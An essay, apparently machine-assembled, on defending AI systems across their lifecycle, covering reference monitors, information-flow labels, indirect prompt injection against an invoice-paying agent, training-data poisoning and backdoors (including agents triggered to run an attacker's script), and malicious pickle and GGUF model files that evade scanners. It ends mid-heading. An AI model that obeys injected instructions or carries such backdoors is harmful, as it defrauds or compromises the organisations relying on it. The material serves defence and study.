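# Defending AI systems across their lifecycle: provenance, least privilege and policy enforced outside the model

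## The parts of an AI system and the security rules of 1972 to 1988

An AI system in use is a model surrounded by ordinary software. The model, usually a large language model, takes in text and produces text. The harness is the program around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. A tool call is a structured request by the model for the harness to do something, such as send an email or make a payment. A model and harness that can act through tools make up an agent. Securing such a system means protecting the model, the software, and all the material that goes into either. Many of the defences now in use descend from work on shared mainframes in the 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer.

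### Parts and stages

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives separate advice for designing, developing, deploying and operating an agent. The stages matter because an attacker who cannot reach the running system may have been able to compromise it months earlier, through a dataset or software package that a developer downloaded.

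| Part | What it is | Where an attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which the model learns | Development: an outsider plants harmful examples in a source that the developer collects |
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up the model, kept in files | Development and deployment: someone alters or swaps a file on its way to the user |
| Retrieval index | A searchable copy of documents, whose results go into the prompt | Operation: someone adds a document that a search will later return |
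| Memory | Notes that the harness keeps between sessions | Operation: hostile text gets into a note and returns in later sessions |
| Harness | The software around the model | Design and deployment: a developer leaves a route around a check, or an administrator misconfigures one |
| Tools | Functions for mail, search, payment and so on | Deployment and operation: a third-party tool has a misleading description or returns hostile text |
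| Credentials | The keys and tokens with which tools act | Design and operation: the owner grants too much access, or a thief copies a key |
| Build and serving software | The packages and servers that assemble and run everything else | Development and deployment: an attacker compromises a package that the system depends on |

The parts also differ in how quickly a defender can repair them. A company can revoke a stolen key in minutes, but a model that learned from poisoned data may need retraining.

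### An invoice assistant and its attacker

Suppose a company gives its accounts department an agent for handling invoices. The agent can read suppliers' emails, search the company's contracts and make payments through a bank tool. A clerk asks it to pay the invoices due this week. The harness puts the request, the emails and the relevant contract passages into a prompt. The model then compares each invoice with its contract and issues a tool call for each payment. The company also keeps a register of every approved supplier's bank account.

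Suppose someone sends the assistant an email containing a line, invisible to a human reader, that gives a new bank account for the supplier. If the model acts on the line, the company pays a stranger, even though nobody has broken into its systems. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in untrusted content so that the model follows them. Untrusted content is any text the system reads that an attacker could have written, which for this assistant means the whole inbox.

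Defenders usually assume that such an attacker can do a good deal. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), the attacker writes the content of at least one untrusted channel, knows the system's design, including its defences, and can revise the attack after watching it fail. The attacker cannot reach the model's weights or the code that enforces policy. The assumption that the weights are out of reach is too optimistic for a company that gets its data and model files from elsewhere. A threat model for the whole lifecycle therefore has to include an attacker who controls one upstream source, whether a dataset, a model file or a software package.

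*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) covers both cases by assuming that the model can be manipulated arbitrarily. It leaves the model outside the trusted computing base, the set of components on which security depends. A check on payments then has the same job whether the model went wrong because of an email or because of its training. The code that labels inputs, checks requests and enforces the result must still be trusted. If the attacker's one package is in that code, the assumption no longer holds and the defence fails.

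The clerk's own request counts as trusted, which is also a weak spot because a clerk may paste a supplier's text into it. Zheng and colleagues' prototype handles this conservatively and blocks pasted text from filling any field that confers authority.

### Checking every access

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of an Air Force panel on shared computers. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write programs to reach other people's data. An AI agent that has read a hostile email is in much the same position, because it is already inside the system with valid credentials and may be following the sender's instructions.

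The panel's most lasting idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of authorised references. The list can be represented as a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object, and entries such as READ or EXECUTE where they meet. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. First, nobody must be able to tamper with it, since an attacker who can rewrite a check can bypass it. Second, it must run on every access, and any program exempt from it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards. Third, it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for believing it works in all cases.

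Honeywell machines of the day did not meet these requirements. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own memory, but the operating system's supervisor, which handled input and output for the user, mostly ran with that check switched off. The supervisor could not itself qualify as the monitor, because with supporting software it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. A language model with billions of parameters is much harder still to verify. This is a reason to control a model's payments with an external policy, a rule that deterministic code outside the model checks before an action takes effect, rather than with a second model that judges them.

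Nor did Anderson think that testing could stand in for analysis. "Tiger teams", which tried to break into systems in order to find their flaws, could show that a system was insecure, but a team that found nothing left its security simply unknown. (No known team had yet come away empty-handed.)

For the invoice assistant, a reference monitor is a small program in front of the bank tool that checks the payee's account against the supplier register on every payment. It gives little protection if the assistant can also reach the bank through a browser. It also relies on something else to establish who the clerk is, because Anderson left authentication, physical security and the protection of communications out of the concept.

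In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder at MIT added a set of design principles, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. Least privilege means giving each program and user only the access the task needs, which limits the damage from an error or a takeover. The invoice assistant, for instance, needs access to the accounts mailbox but no one else's, and it doesn't need to edit contracts. Fail-safe defaults means refusing access unless it has been explicitly permitted. One reason for this is that mistakes are easier to notice. If the company leaves a genuine supplier off its approved list, the payment fails and somebody soon complains. If it instead relied on a list of banned accounts and left out a fraudster, the payment would go through and might never be noticed.

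Complete mediation extends the second of Anderson's requirements over time. The system must check every access, including those during start-up and recovery, and designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves effort by reusing the result of an earlier check. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the danger with a hypothetical support agent that relies on cached authorisation decisions. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, uses the stale permission to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The invoice assistant would make an equivalent mistake if it approved a supplier on Monday and kept relying on that approval to make payments after the company had removed the supplier.

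### Following information after it has been read

An access check settles whether a program may open a file. It does not settle where the contents go next, and Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, built a model for that question. Every object has a security class. The relation A → B means that information of class A may flow into class B, and an operator, ⊕, gives the class of anything computed from inputs of two classes. If a program computes a value from objects a₁ to aₙ, whose classes are A₁ to Aₙ, it may store the result in an object of fixed class B only when

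A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B.

Denning showed that, under a few assumptions, the classes form a lattice, in which any two classes have a least upper bound, the lowest class into which information from both may flow. The assumptions include that the number of classes is finite and that if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may flow from A to C. For example, classes can be sets of tags. The operator ⊕ is then set union, and information may flow from one class to another when the second contains every tag in the first.

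Tags of this kind are information-flow labels, and they suit the invoice assistant well. Each value's label lists the suppliers whose confidential terms the value draws on. A contract with a firm called Alder has the label {Alder}, and an email from its competitor Birch has {Birch}. A reply drafted from both has {Alder, Birch}. The harness refuses to send that reply to Birch, because the label on a message to Birch may list only Birch.

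Some leaks, which Denning called implicit flows, are harder to see. Denning's example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts at a nonzero value. Anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. The assistant produces an implicit flow if it accepts Birch's quote only when the quote undercuts Alder's price, because Birch learns something about Alder's price from the acceptance alone. Narisetty and colleagues say that a side channel in CaMeL, a 2025 agent design that tags values with their origin, is the same problem.

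Labels are also awkward to apply to language models because any word of a model's output may depend on any word of its prompt. The only cautious label for the output is therefore the combination of every label in the prompt. Denning described an early system that similarly gave each process the combined class of everything it had read. Under such a rule, labels quickly become more restrictive, until few destinations are allowed to receive the output.

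A system must protect the integrity of data as well as its secrecy. When the company makes a payment, it cares more about whether the account number is genuine than about who sees it. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) set out rules for integrity. Its example was a database of interstate transport routes that many unimportant programs might read but that military logistics would depend on in an emergency. No single secrecy level fits a file that everyone may read and almost no one may change, so Biba gave subjects and objects a separate integrity level and proposed several policies for using it.

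The low-water-mark policy is the one closest to an agent's situation. When a subject s reads an object o, its integrity level falls to the lower of the two:

new level of s = min(level of s, level of o).

From then on the subject may modify only objects at or below its new level, and may call only other programs at or below it. A short proof shows that information cannot pass through any chain of reads and writes into an object of higher integrity than the one where it began. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends nearly the same rule for language models. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party. David C credits this rule to a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

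Applied strictly, the rule stops the attack on the invoice assistant but also prevents the assistant from doing its job. Reading a supplier's email lowers the assistant to the supplier's level, and suppliers aren't allowed to make payments from the company's account. MITRE acknowledged in 1977 that a program can lose access to objects it needs through its own actions, and that the only remedy is to start again.

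There are two ways to loosen the rule. A trusted person can endorse a particular action, as when the clerk confirms a payee. Or, as Zheng and colleagues propose, the system can label single fields instead of the whole agent. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from PDFs and open an issue in a named software repository. Text from the PDFs may fill the body of the issue, but only the user's request may fill the name of the repository. Similarly, for invoices, an email could supply the invoice number and the contract could cap the amount, but only the register could supply the bank account. When Zheng and colleagues merged their four kinds of source into a single trusted context, their checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. These events came from replays of existing benchmarks, with no attacker adapting to the labels, so the result supports keeping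 sources separate but doesn't measure how well the design would resist such an attacker.

### The confused deputy

The last of the older ideas comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler could write debugging output to any file the user named. It also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

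Every access passed its check, because the compiler had permission to write to that directory and the user had permission to run the compiler. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and authorise the holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, the user would supply another for the debugging file, and a file name alone would not be enough to open a file.

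The invoice assistant is the same kind of deputy, a program that someone without its authority can trick into misusing that authority. It can make payments for the company, and it reads account numbers written by strangers. With capabilities, the clerk's request would include tokens for the registered accounts of the suppliers due for payment, and no text in an email could create another token. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar scenario, in which a procurement agent has wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who has compromised a minor tool in the agent's workflow alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because the agent acts under its own trusted identity.

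### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers tend to recognise prompt injection as SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. A vulnerable program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a form. If that text has the syntax of a command, the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the command with an empty slot, which fixes its structure. The database then fills the slot with the visitor's text and treats it only as a value, so nothing the visitor types can become a command.

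A prompt has no such slot. A parser can tell a command from a value in SQL because SQL has a formal grammar, but natural language has no grammar that would allow this. Narisetty and colleagues also point out that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they occur. The harness can put markers around the supplier's email, but the model processes the markers as more text. David C writes that inside a model there is only ever the "next token". Training and filters lower the success rate of attacks, but they do not create a boundary between instructions and data.

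An invoice is a request to pay. A supplier may also legitimately ask to split a bill in two or give notice of a real change of bank, and the assistant is useful because it can act on such requests. Even a system that perfectly separated instructions from data could not determine which of these requests to act on. The company needs to know who is asking and what that party has the right to ask for, and it cannot establish either from the wording of the email.

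David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection because the comparison leads people to expect a complete fix. In this view, a classical confused deputy can be repaired, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so its owners can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. Narisetty and colleagues put the two attacks in one family and draw from SQL injection the more hopeful lesson that structure succeeded where detecting bad input had failed. Both sources nevertheless recommend deterministic checks outside the model. These can work somewhat like a parameterised query. For example, the payment tool can have a payee field that only the register may fill, whatever the model has read. This protects only that field, so a hostile email can still cause the model to pay the right supplier too early or give the clerk a false summary.

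How much remaining risk is acceptable depends on the tool. David C advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to everything the model can call, and to consider doing without a language model if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The Australian Signals Directorate goes further and would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which on a plain reading excludes paying invoices. An assistant with unrestricted use of a bank account fails both tests, but one that can pay only registered accounts, up to the amount in the contract, could arguably meet David C's.

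## Checking where training data came from, 2017 to 2026

In data poisoning, an attacker places harmful examples in a model's training data before anyone uses the model. The aim is often to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates. For example, a backdoored invoice model could read thousands of invoices correctly and misread only those with a certain phrase in the footer.

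### A backdoor that passes the acceptance test

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was an early and clear demonstration of a trojan, though *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with an earlier one, hidden in a neural network's weights in 2013. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train an image classifier and accepts the result if it scores well on images the customer has kept back. The dishonest firm copies some of the training images, adds a small mark to each copy, gives the copies a false label and trains the classifier on both the originals and the copies.

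With handwritten digits, the mark could be a single bright pixel in the corner. The researchers tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the network gave marked images the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time. They then trained a road-sign detector to classify stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs, and it did so for about 90% of the marked signs in their test. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

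A customer who tests only with clean images will never see this behaviour. Retraining didn't reliably remove it. When the researchers retrained a backdoored American sign classifier on clean images of Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs but 61.6% on marked ones.

The attacker in these experiments controlled the whole training process. A developer that trains its own models avoids this threat, but it still gets most of its data from strangers.

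### Two ways into a public dataset

Much of the research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get examples into a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how an attacker could do this.

Their "split-view" attack exploits the way curators publish large image collections. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, curators publish a list of web addresses with captions instead of the pictures themselves. Each user then downloads the pictures, perhaps years later, when some of the domain names have expired. Anyone can buy an expired domain and serve a different picture from the old address. The attacker can't change the captions but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

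In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images, by buying domains that hosted some of them for about $60 a year. That share is roughly 40,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. To test the effect, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing images on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total to buy. A model trained on that copy misclassified a targeted picture as the attacker intended in 60% of trials. The researchers also bought a few expired domains and logged the requests they received, which showed that people were still downloading even the older datasets. They searched two datasets for signs that anyone had carried out the attack and found none.

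"Frontrunning" requires an attacker to control content for only a few minutes. Wikipedia asks people not to crawl its live site and instead publishes a snapshot twice a month. The snapshot software visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and edit the article just beforehand. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but if they revert the edit after the software has copied the article, they repair only the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, although they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that. Several smaller Wikipedias looked more exposed, and the median across the other languages they studied was 8.2%.

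Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point to public discussion pages, where an attacker can post text on somebody else's website without buying or breaking into anything. Developers clean and filter what they crawl, so the text may not reach a training set. Graf and colleagues built an analysis called HalfLife to estimate whether such text survives this filtering.

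### The 250-document result

Earlier experiments on language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model that learns from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the attacker would have to plant 260 million of them. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text, and trained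 each configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity (roughly, the unpredictability) of the models' output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

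Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference to the attack's success. One possible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success, which depended on the number of poisoned examples.

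The experiment used a backdoor that produces gibberish, which is easy to teach and measure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, published in August 2026, argues that this does not show that 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing policy in a frontier model, and that such models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues had left open whether harder behaviours need more documents, and they did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

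### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Evidence is mixed on whether planted behaviours survive later training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises earlier work in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then put the models through ordinary assistant training. Three of the four planted behaviours measurably survived: producing gibberish, holding a false belief and revealing the prompt. The fourth, switching off refusals, persisted less well. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor planted during fine-tuning that stopped working after clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

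Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested an agent's actions rather than its text. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, and then trained them on only clean data to be command-line agents. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server when the trigger appeared.

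The backdoor survived every stage of the clean training. The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the 4-billion-parameter agent, and on 51.9% and 13.1% with the two smaller models. These figures overstate the risk of any single run, but the researchers argue that the count is fair because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. A rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, worked on only 10.5% of prompts with the largest model.

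Hu and colleagues also cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or about half a million tokens. In a single training run with the rare string, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with a similar amount of poisoned text. The comparison is rough because the models and measures differ, but it suggests that an attacker has to plant more text to get a useful action than to get nonsense.

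### Hashes, snapshots and records of changes

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance on training data, with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. For public datasets, the guidance largely adopts the remedies that Carlini and colleagues had proposed, beginning with hashes.

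A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short value, and changing even one character of the file gives a different value. The curator records the hash when collecting the file. Whoever uses the file later computes the hash again and discards the file if the two values differ. Suppose the company with the invoice assistant fine-tunes its model on three files and keeps this manifest (the hashes are invented and shortened):

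| File | Source | Collected | Hash at collection | Hash before training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoices.csv | Company archive | 3 March | 9f2c | 9f2c | Accept |
| layouts.csv | Public download | 3 March | 41ab | d07e | Reject |
| corrections.csv | Clerks' feedback | 4 March | 77e0 | 77e0 | Accept |

The hash check reveals that someone altered layouts.csv after 3 March. But it misses the poison in corrections.csv, because a dishonest clerk added false corrections on 2 March, before the company computed any hash. The two values match, and the file goes into training. A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since its hash was recorded. A digital signature also identifies who vouched for the file, as it does for finished model files, but that person may not have noticed the poison.

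Strict checking also discards a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 download of a 3.3-million-image dataset. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because websites resize and re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. A perceptual hash tolerates such changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that also passes the check. After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing SHA-256 hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download tool.

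The check is useless if nobody runs it. Gu and colleagues found a widely used image model whose published hash did not match the file on offer. Its page had 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. (The maintainer had probably just forgotten to update the hash.)

Dated snapshots give everyone the same copy of a changing source, but they are also what makes frontrunning possible. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia visit its articles in random order over a longer period. If editors take an average time Δ to notice a bad edit and the snapshot takes time T, the share of articles protected from a randomly timed edit is about

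1 − Δ/T.

This is about 90% when Δ is 2.5 hours and T is 24 hours, provided the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold the snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Neither remedy works against an edit that looks correct to a human reader.

General web crawls have no trusted original to compare against. The NSA guidance suggests relying on agreement between many sites, for example by accepting an image caption only if it appears widely. It advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly.

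Developers rarely train on files exactly as they collected them. They remove duplicates, filter out bad pages and crop images, and each step produces a file with a new hash. The manifest therefore needs a line for every step, listing the input and output hashes, the program that made the change and the person responsible. Under the guidance, that person signs the revision, and the record sits in an append-only database, where nobody can quietly rewrite an old entry. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the data. Such records would show the company which models were trained on the dishonest clerk's corrections and might need retraining, though they would not have kept the corrections out.

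### Who may add data

An allowlist restricts collection to approved sources. That is feasible for the invoice assistant, which can learn mainly from the company's own archive, but much less feasible for a general model that needs text from all over the web. An approved website can also contain material nobody approved, because its domain may change hands and its comment pages may be open to anyone.

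Filters can remove some poisoned documents, but even removing most of them may not be enough, because Souly and colleagues needed only 250. If an attacker gets 10,000 poisoned pages into a crawl and a filter removes 97% of them, 300 remain.

Fine-tuning data is smaller, so a company can protect it more closely. It needs that protection because some of it may come from contractors or users whom the developer hardly knows. Under the guidance, user feedback should meet the same security standards as other training data. The invoice company could let clerks submit corrections to a queue and allow only a separate reviewer to move them into the training set. This follows Biba's rule that a less trusted source should not write directly to a more trusted file. The reviewer would see only what had changed since the last approved version, and might notice that twenty new corrections all contained the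 same odd footer.

A careful reader can still miss poisoned documents that look ordinary. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were plausible technical writing rather than fake conversations with an agent. They stated the attacker's rule as a fact in, for example, a note about a routine software fix.

### Why adding clean data can backfire

The guidance also recommends adding more clean data, so that clean examples outnumber a few poisoned ones and the model "forgets" them. It suggests creating some of this data by slightly varying existing examples. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, extra clean data made little difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases where it strengthened the attack.

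In one experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had produced for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on both sets answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none that didn't.

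According to Clarke and colleagues, the poisoned lists always combine the task (continuing numbers) with the trigger (the name), so the model has no basis for learning which of them goes with German. It tends to associate German with the task, and the effect does not show up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists that omit the name rule out the task, leaving the trigger as the cue for German.

The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated instruction data did not produce it. The researchers tested small models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and studied fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Even so, the result suggests that a reviewer could train a test model on a suspicious batch alone, see nothing wrong and approve it. A safer test would mix the batch with the data it will join.

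### Searching a finished model for triggers

According to the guidance, sudden changes in a model's performance are more likely to mean an attack than gradual ones. But a backdoor can leave performance on ordinary inputs unchanged. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean version. To find a backdoor, a tester has to guess the trigger or recover it from the weights.

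*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored models for researchers to practise on. The tester has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison, and does not know whether the model has a backdoor. A company that has downloaded somebody else's model is in much the same position.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search method that finds phrases close to some backdoor triggers. For a model that misbehaved when a prompt began with a special "deployment" marker, the method's top suggestions were phrases about deployment, but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator would know where to look next, but an automatic test that checked only for bad behaviour would have passed the model.

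Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, whatever triggered them, using sandboxes, narrow permissions and human confirmation for risky operations.

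## Safe model files and signed models, 2019 to 2026

Few companies train a language model from scratch. The invoice company would more likely download one from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish models, and then fine-tune it. Besides a backdoor in the weights, the download could contain code that runs when the file is opened, or it could come from an impostor using a well-known publisher's name. Safer file formats guard against hidden code, and digital signatures help expose impostors.

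### Why opening a pickle file can run code

Python's built-in pickle tool saves objects to disk. PyTorch, the main library for developing models, adopted pickle as its official format in 2018 (Liu, Meng and colleagues, *The Art of Hide and Seek*, 2025).

A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order to rebuild a saved object. The instructions can import a function by name and call it with values supplied by the file. A legitimate file might call a PyTorch function that turns a block of numbers into a layer of weights, but a malicious file can call a function that runs commands on the user's computer. These commands run while the file is loading, so testing the model afterwards is too late to stop them. The Python documentation warns that pickle "is not secure" and that people should open only data they trust.

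In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that holds only weights. A file begins with a header of at most 100 MB that describes each array of numbers, and the numbers follow. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so even an attacker who controls the whole file cannot instruct the loader to run code.

An attacker could still exploit a bug in the loader, so Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned an audit from the security firm Trail of Bits (2023). EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports no critical flaw that would let a safetensors file run code. The auditors did find that the tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could run malicious code. The converter has to open the PyTorch file first, so a company should run it on an isolated machine.

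### How much pickle remains in 2026

Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face's hub, and the project moved to the vendor-neutral PyTorch Foundation in April 2026 (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). But pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. Those repositories had 2.1 billion downloads a month, up from 500 million two years earlier. Most of the downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many users may never have opened the pickle version.

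*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most recent count, found pickle in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, or 9.3%. This is lower than the 45% that Kellas and colleagues found, but their count included older repositories, so the two figures do not measure a one-year fall. They suggest that most new publishers avoid pickle while older models stay in circulation. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM still published pickle files in the new repositories, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

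### Restricted loaders and scanners

A company that needs a model available only in pickle can limit what the file may do. PyTorch's "weights-only" loader, the default since version 2.6, blocks any function not on a short list. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, but it can also block legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% contained a model the loader would reject. Some libraries turn off the restriction so that their own models will load.

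Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which analyzes a library's source code to work out which functions its models need, and blocks the rest. In their tests, it stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones.

Scanners inspect a file before anyone opens it. Many check the functions named in the file against a list of dangerous ones, but an attacker can choose a harmless-looking function that calls a dangerous one. Liu and colleagues found 133 usable functions of this kind, and 89% of them got past even the best scanner they tested. They also found 22 ways that five common libraries load pickle data, some through archives or compressed files. Existing scanners missed 19 of these entirely.

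Stricter scanners raise too many alarms. In *Beyond F1* (2026), Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues ran three scanners on artificial test cases, 70 malicious and 65 harmless:

| Scanner | Cases with a verdict | Malicious cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 67 of 135 | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 |
| Fickling | 110 of 135 | 60 of 70 | 50 of 65 |
| ModelAudit | 135 of 135 | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 |

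ModelScan was right every time it returned a verdict, so a score based only on its verdicts would be perfect, but it returned none on 48 of the malicious cases. A company that treats a missing verdict as a pass would load all 48. The harmless cases that the other two scanners flagged contained a kind of custom code that can be dangerous. Those warnings had some basis, but staff who see them on nearly every file will soon ignore them.

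Qin and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by looking at how a file uses each function. Their scanner, DITTO, follows the loading process without running the risky calls, then gives a summary to a language model, which judges whether the calls make sense for loading a model. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. But DITTO is partly a model-level defence, because the language model reads text that the attacker may have written. It can help an engineer decide what to inspect, but using safetensors makes it unnecessary to judge the calls at all.

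Users also can't assume that a hub has scanned the files it hosts. Of the hubs that *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared, only Hugging Face had active, documented scanning. PyTorch Hub ran Python code from repositories and added no protection of its own.

### Code and templates beside the weights

A model repository usually contains more than weights. It may also include configuration files and Python code, which a safe weights format doesn't secure. Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image, video and audio models, has a setting that blocks a repository's own code unless the user allows it. Researchers at Zafran Labs found three ways around this setting, according to The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026). The library ran its check during one request to the hub and fetched files in a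 later one, so it could run code it had never checked. This broke the old rule of complete mediation, which requires every access to be checked. The maintainers fixed the flaws in May 2026.

The text in a model file can also be a risk. People who run models on their own computers often use GGUF, another format that holds data rather than Python instructions. A GGUF file includes a chat template, which the software uses to turn each conversation into a prompt. Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face for *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the publisher hid Windows malware after the weights, where loading the model would not run it, and later changed the template so that the model would print a command for unpacking the malware.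 A person or an agent still had to run that command. Five models is a tiny number, but the scan could count only those that used methods it was able to detect.

### How to sign a model

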